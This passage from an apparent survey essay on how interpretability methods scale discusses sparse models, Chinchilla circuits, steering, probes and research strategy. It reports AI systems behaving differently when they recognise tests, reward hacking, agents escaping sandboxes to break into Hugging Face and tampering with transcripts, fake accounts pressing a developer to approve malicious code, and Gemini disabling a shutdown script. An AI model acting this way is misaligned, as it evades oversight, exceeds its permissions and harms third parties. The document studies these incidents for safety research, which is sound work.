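The router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends only punctuation to one expert, every neuron in that expert will have its strongest activations on punctuation, even if it would have responded to many other things. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. When the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead, the neurons looked almost as selective,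 so much of their apparent selectivity in those models comes from the sorting.

It is unclear whether this applies to Goodfire's results, because inneratom-ai has not run the check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity. Cammarata's estimate concerns Qwen3-32B, a dense model, so it is not directly affected. The group plans a separate labelling study to test that estimate.

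Another response, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), asks which prompts and documents Goodfire's conclusions rest on. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problems in unfamiliar situations, so descriptions that work on ordinary text might fail where people most need them. The post suggests testing them on jailbreaks, nonsense, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes the standard that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

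### Training a model with few connections

A circuit can be unreadable even when each of its neurons is clear, if each neuron connects to thousands of others, as with the 100,000 edges in the agreement task. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI addressed this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by keeping only the largest weights after each training step and setting the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

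Researchers tested the models on simple tasks with Python code. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could while it could still do the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar training loss.

In one task, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. One MLP neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another distinguishes the two kinds. An attention head later uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type. The circuit consists of these two neurons, one query-key channel and one value channel of the head, and five channels of the residual stream. The circuit could do the task with the rest of the model ablated, and the model failed without the circuit.

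For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. A larger model can recover some of the lost ability, but Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of equal ability. They had trouble keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is fewer than GPT-2 small has.

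The circuits also describe only the sparse model. To connect them to ordinary models, the team trained sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with learned mappings that translate activations between the two. In preliminary results, changing an interpretable part of the sparse model could produce a corresponding change in the ordinary one.

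## How the techniques have fared on large models, 2023 to 2026

Gao and colleagues made circuits readable by training a different kind of model. Two years earlier, in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) had tried the methods from GPT-2 small directly on an ordinary large model, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. Chinchilla has 80 layers of 64 attention heads, or 5,120 in total, compared with 144 in GPT-2 small.

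### Choosing a letter in Chinchilla

The team chose to study multiple-choice question answering because small models lack this ability. They used MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 questions on subjects from high school biology to accounting. Chinchilla picked the right letter (A, B, C or D) 68% of the time. Versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, about the same as guessing.

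The 7-billion-parameter version did slightly better, at 32%, when the team scored it on the text of the answers, so it had some of the knowledge but could not turn it into a letter. The team suspects that smaller models fail at this step because multiple-choice questions are rare in training text, not because the step is hard.

Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla gets from the correct answer to its letter in multiple-choice questions, but not how it determines which answer is correct. They used six topics that the model performs well on.

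They first measured each part's direct effect on the output. Because the residual stream is a sum, a part with output $f$ adds a separate amount to every token's score:

$$\Delta = \frac{W_U f}{\text{RMS}}$$

Here $W_U$ is the output matrix, and RMS is the number the final normalisation step divides the stream by. The team held this number fixed, then subtracted the average over the four letters. If a head adds 0.9 to the score for A and 0.1 to each of the others, the average is 0.3, so its net effect on A is 0.6. A head that adds 0.5 to all four letters has a net effect of zero, because it doesn't change the differences between their scores. One run per prompt gives these numbers for every head and MLP.

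Over 128 prompts, 45 of the model's 5,200 heads and MLPs (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect. To check this, the team copied the outputs of all 45 from a prompt with one right answer into a run on another prompt. This recovered most of the model's performance on the first prompt's answer.

The most informative group was the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the last position to the letter of the right answer and raise that letter's score. Each letter comes before its answer's text, and a transformer only passes information forwards, so the activation at "B" cannot contain anything about the text of answer B. The model therefore probably identifies the answer first and then finds its letter. Tracing backwards from these heads supported this by showing that head 18 in layer 24 moves information from the text of the right answer to the last position,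 where the correct letter heads use it in their queries.

Some of the complications seen in GPT-2 small also appeared. The two parts with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects when the team patched them one at a time. The team had no satisfying explanation but suspected that later parts weaken scores that are too strong.

### What the correct letter heads represent

The team next studied what information determines where the correct letter heads attend. They could compress the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without losing performance. In the head with the largest direct effect, the keys formed four clusters, one for each letter, at the corners of a tetrahedron.

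Any four points fit into three dimensions once their average is removed, so the compression shows that the heads mainly track which of the four options is right, but not how they represent the options. A cluster could stand for "the second item in a list" or just for "the letter B".

Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the three dimensions encoded position in the list, and tested this by changing the prompts. Changing the punctuation between the answers or removing the introductory sentence made no significant difference. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals such as O, E, B and P, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss (a measure of how little probability the model gives to the right answer). With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did poorly, and the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

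So the heads seem to use both a general signal for position in a list and something specific to the letters A to D. With random letters, the main head's queries and keys pointed in roughly the same directions but were weaker. The team summarised how the heads work in a few lines of pseudocode, but warned that its variable names are only roughly right. For example, the pseudocode would not reliably predict what the heads do with options labelled 1, 2, C and D.

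The study's methods for finding important parts worked on a model more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 small. But the team only partly succeeded in explaining what those parts represent, even though it had chosen to study a simple step in a rigid format.

### Does attention design matter more than size?

Circuits may also depend on how a model is built. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared circuits for indirect objects, induction heads and the recall of facts in the Pythia models, which use standard attention, and the Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. At similar sizes, the Qwen2.5 circuits were more stable and far more concentrated, meaning that fewer parts carried the effect.

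The comparison is suggestive, but the two families also differ in training data and MLP design. Isolating the effect of attention would require models that differ only in their attention mechanism. The study also found that in Qwen2.5 models above a certain size, the circuit for recalling facts collapsed to a single bottleneck. All Qwen2.5 models use grouped-query attention, so that feature alone cannot explain the change.

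The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters and the largest open Qwen2.5 model has 72 billion. Unlike many current models, neither family splits its MLPs into experts, so the results may not carry over to frontier models. A bottleneck is also easier to find than to explain, because a part that many facts pass through may do many things. Chinchilla's correct letter heads were hard to describe even though the team studied them on one narrow task.

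### Steering a model that recognises tests

Since Anthropic traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the best-known practical use of a model's internals has relied on a technique much simpler than circuit tracing. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes it.

When Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising evaluations, and when it recognised one, it chose the most ethical action, so the tests were measuring this awareness more than alignment.

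Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic weakened the awareness with a steering vector, a direction in activation space associated with being in a test. In its simplest form, steering replaces the activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With the vector subtracted, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases.

This is good evidence that the score of 0% was misleading, but weaker evidence about the true rate. The 8% may be too low, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested. It may also be too high, because pushing activations far enough in almost any direction can disturb a model's behaviour. The experiment also doesn't explain how the model recognises a test, since it needed only a direction that influences the behaviour.

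Nanda and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders did not beat the steering vector at this task. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda used the case to argue that researchers should judge techniques by how well they perform a task that matters for safety.

### Monitoring and debugging with activations

Probes are another simple tool, and companies want them for monitoring because they need little computation once trained. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Goodfire trained probes to detect it in real time.

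A probe used as a monitor only needs to correlate reliably with cheating, so the usual objection to probes, that the model may not use the information they find, matters less here. But a probe can't provide enough evidence for the title's claim that models "know" they are cheating. It may also fail on kinds of cheating that were absent from its training data.

In May 2026, Anthropic published natural language autoencoders, which convert activation vectors into English descriptions. According to Bleeding Edge AI's *Anthropic Read Claude's Mind to Fix a Production Bug* (2026), Anthropic used them to catch a version of Claude cheating on an evaluation and to diagnose a fault in the language of the model's output, which it fixed in Claude Opus 4.6. A fluent description of an activation can still be wrong, so a diagnosis is more convincing if a fix based on it works.

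RSS Parrot's feed of the Anthropic team's papers, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, lists two related projects. In one, the team trained language models to answer questions about their own activations. In the other, it found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that these representations influence what the model writes.

Researchers are also improving the J-lens, whose averages include some very noisy measurements. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts a layer's activations into clusters, measures each cluster separately and learns how much weight to give it. In practice, the weighting mostly discards clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, the new version more reliably revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. They present this as an early, informal result.

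### What investigators used after the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their evidence was about 1,300 transcripts, the agents' written reasoning and a message board.

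In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) searched the reports for signs that anyone had examined the model's internals. The words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" do not appear in METR's 91 pages or OpenAI's 51. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. An unreported study is possible, but the published account of the incident does not rely on any of this field's techniques.

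The transcripts were not fully reliable. The agents believed a scorer would read the transcripts and researched ways to alter or delete them. METR found successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. These were all small, but METR could not rule out having missed better ones.

However, OpenAI says its usual monitoring of written reasoning was not running at the time, and that this monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. If so, reading text would have been enough to catch the agents. The argument for also reading activations is stronger when investigators want to know why a model acted as it did, or when the model has edited the text.

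*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic found three of them with an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth after discovering that it had missed some transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The second scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

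In all four incidents, the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected it to the real internet. The transcript alone may not show whether the model believed the prompt. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Those two terms describe behaviour, and a mechanistic account would have to show what inside the model produced it.

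During tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models realised they were being tested, as XenoSpectrum reported in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better tools could settle the dispute. One way to investigate is to subtract a direction for test awareness, as Lindsey's team did with Sonnet 4.5, but this would not give a final answer unless it removed the awareness completely.

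### Why two laboratories changed direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. It now works on what it calls pragmatic interpretability. According to Wiblin's summary of an interview three months earlier, Nanda considered the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

Nanda and colleagues give several reasons. Models now show behaviours that matter for safety, so researchers can study real problems instead of stand-ins. The field's useful results have come from a very incomplete understanding of models, and near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach. The team also thinks powerful AI may arrive fairly soon, so it favours work that could help in time.

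Another reason is that researchers easily fool themselves. The team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, mainly by reducing their reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. It does not know what those improvements meant, because nobody could say how small the error had to be for the features to be useful. It learned much more from trying to use the features for a task, though the results were often disappointing.

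The team now starts each project with a "proxy task", a measurable task on today's models that should indicate progress towards a larger goal. The task can be about understanding, as in the exercise where auditors looked for a model's hidden goal.

It then tries the simplest methods first, whether or not they look inside the model. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. Examining activations in a model that large took a lot of resources, so the team read its written reasoning instead. The reasoning suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused the model. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutting down took priority, the model always complied.

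A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team explained a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team's main focus had been a long-term plan to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now concentrates on work that it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing a model's thinking at other levels of abstraction. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had shared the earlier ambition in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, where he hoped that researchers would succeed before models became overwhelmingly powerful.

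Lindsey's reasons have more to do with growing demand than with disappointing methods. One is that written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another is the need to find the causes of incidents like those of 2026 and explain them to the public.

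The two teams' reasons are less compatible than their conclusions. The Gemini investigation was easy because the model wrote down what confused it. If models write down less of their reasoning, as Lindsey expects, the simplest method will work less often, and tools that read activations will matter more.

### The case for full understanding

In December 2025, Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's paper on sparse models, replied to the pragmatic turn in a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. The essay compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by adding print statements, which each reveal a little but can mislead when taken together. A proper debugger lets a programmer see at once which assumptions were wrong. Similarly, fully understanding a model could distinguish between explanations that predict the same outward behaviour, such as that the model is honest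 or that it is scheming.

Gao also argues that understanding stays useful for longer. Future AI may differ greatly from current models, and someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of predicting when it will fail. This is plausible, but it assumes that knowledge of small models will carry over. Google DeepMind's team doubts that it will, and considers GPT-2 small too different from frontier models to be a good default model to study.

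The essay proposes two demanding tests to address the worry that researchers fool themselves. The first replaces the model's real activations with ones predicted from written explanations, and the model should perform as well as before. The second applies causal scrubbing to a circuit. Every method currently scores zero on the strongest versions of such tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Gao takes this as a sign that there is plenty of room to measure progress, but it also shows how far the field is from its goal.

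The best evidence of progress is that circuits have become smaller. The 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit have 1,664 channels. The sparse models can perform tasks of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a researcher can often understand the resulting circuit in a day. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not entirely fair, because OpenAI trained the sparse models to be interpretable. The next aim is an interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018. Such a model might reveal recurring patterns that make larger models easier to understand.

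One commenter on the essay objected that full understanding is unattainable, because models absorb much of the world's detail and no person could hold it all in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. Less certain answers might be enough, but self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer make even those hard to get.

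Another commenter defended the ambitious approach by pointing to a weakness in the pragmatic one. If developers train a model until a signal of bad behaviour disappears, the model may learn to hide the behaviour. Developers who understood the cause of the behaviour could fix that cause instead. This is an advantage of full understanding, but it is not evidence that full understanding is achievable.

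Others still have larger aims. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* expresses confidence that people can build understandable frontier models, and sees the main uncertainty as whether they will do so before superintelligent models are widely used. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full time on this research.

The Alignment Research Center has a different plan, which depends less on a person being able to read the model. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes four steps:

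1. Monitor training to detect structure as the model acquires it.
2. Use that structure to improve an algorithm that estimates the model's behaviour from its internals.
3. Estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.
4. Train the model to reduce that estimate.

Testing a model on samples can miss a failure that occurs once in a billion cases. The proposed estimate would not require observing one. This is still a research programme, and Winer presents the steps as a hoped-for pipeline that lacks several components.

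The two camps disagree less about what the field should do than their titles suggest. Nanda and colleagues accept that basic science may produce rare, large breakthroughs and want some researchers to continue it, but they think too many already do, because it is the work researchers most enjoy. One critic answered that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work, so asking researchers for a path to impact could steer them away from the most important discoveries.

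The choice of research direction depends heavily on how much time there is. One of Gao's supporters would call a direction promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. A team that expects powerful AI much sooner has good reason to choose differently, even if it agrees about the work's eventual chance of success.

### The four kinds of scale

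The evidence is most favourable on the techniques' computational demands. In Chinchilla, one run per prompt was enough to rank every head and MLP, and gradient estimates have eliminated most of the computation needed to search for connections. A probe needs little more than one dot product per token, and steering needs one addition. Training large dictionaries and transcoders still takes a lot of computation, but this limits who can do the research more than what is possible.

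The techniques have explained only a small share of the computation in large models. The 45 parts in Chinchilla account for most of the last step of one task, and the explanation of what they represent was incomplete. A steering vector affects one property of a model's behaviour and leaves the rest unexplained. The number of neurons needed to reproduce a model's predictions has also risen as models have grown. Every method scores zero on the demanding tests that most directly measure the share of the computation explained.

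Human effort has fallen, but mostly for models that researchers designed to be easy to interpret. Each attribution graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku still took hours to study. AI agents could reduce this work. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists work from July 2025 on agents that audit models using interpretability tools. An agent's explanation still needs checking, which may be hard for a person if the explanation is long.

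The gap between using a model's internals and explaining them is largest for the longest behaviours. Probes and steering vectors work on each token separately, so they can run for as long as the model does, which is why Lindsey's team could steer Sonnet 4.5 through whole evaluations. A circuit explanation usually covers only one token, and Nanda and colleagues say that most existing techniques work poorly on agents and long chains of reasoning. A causal account of the Hugging Face breach would have to trace decisions through about 1,300 transcripts and the messages that agents left for one another.
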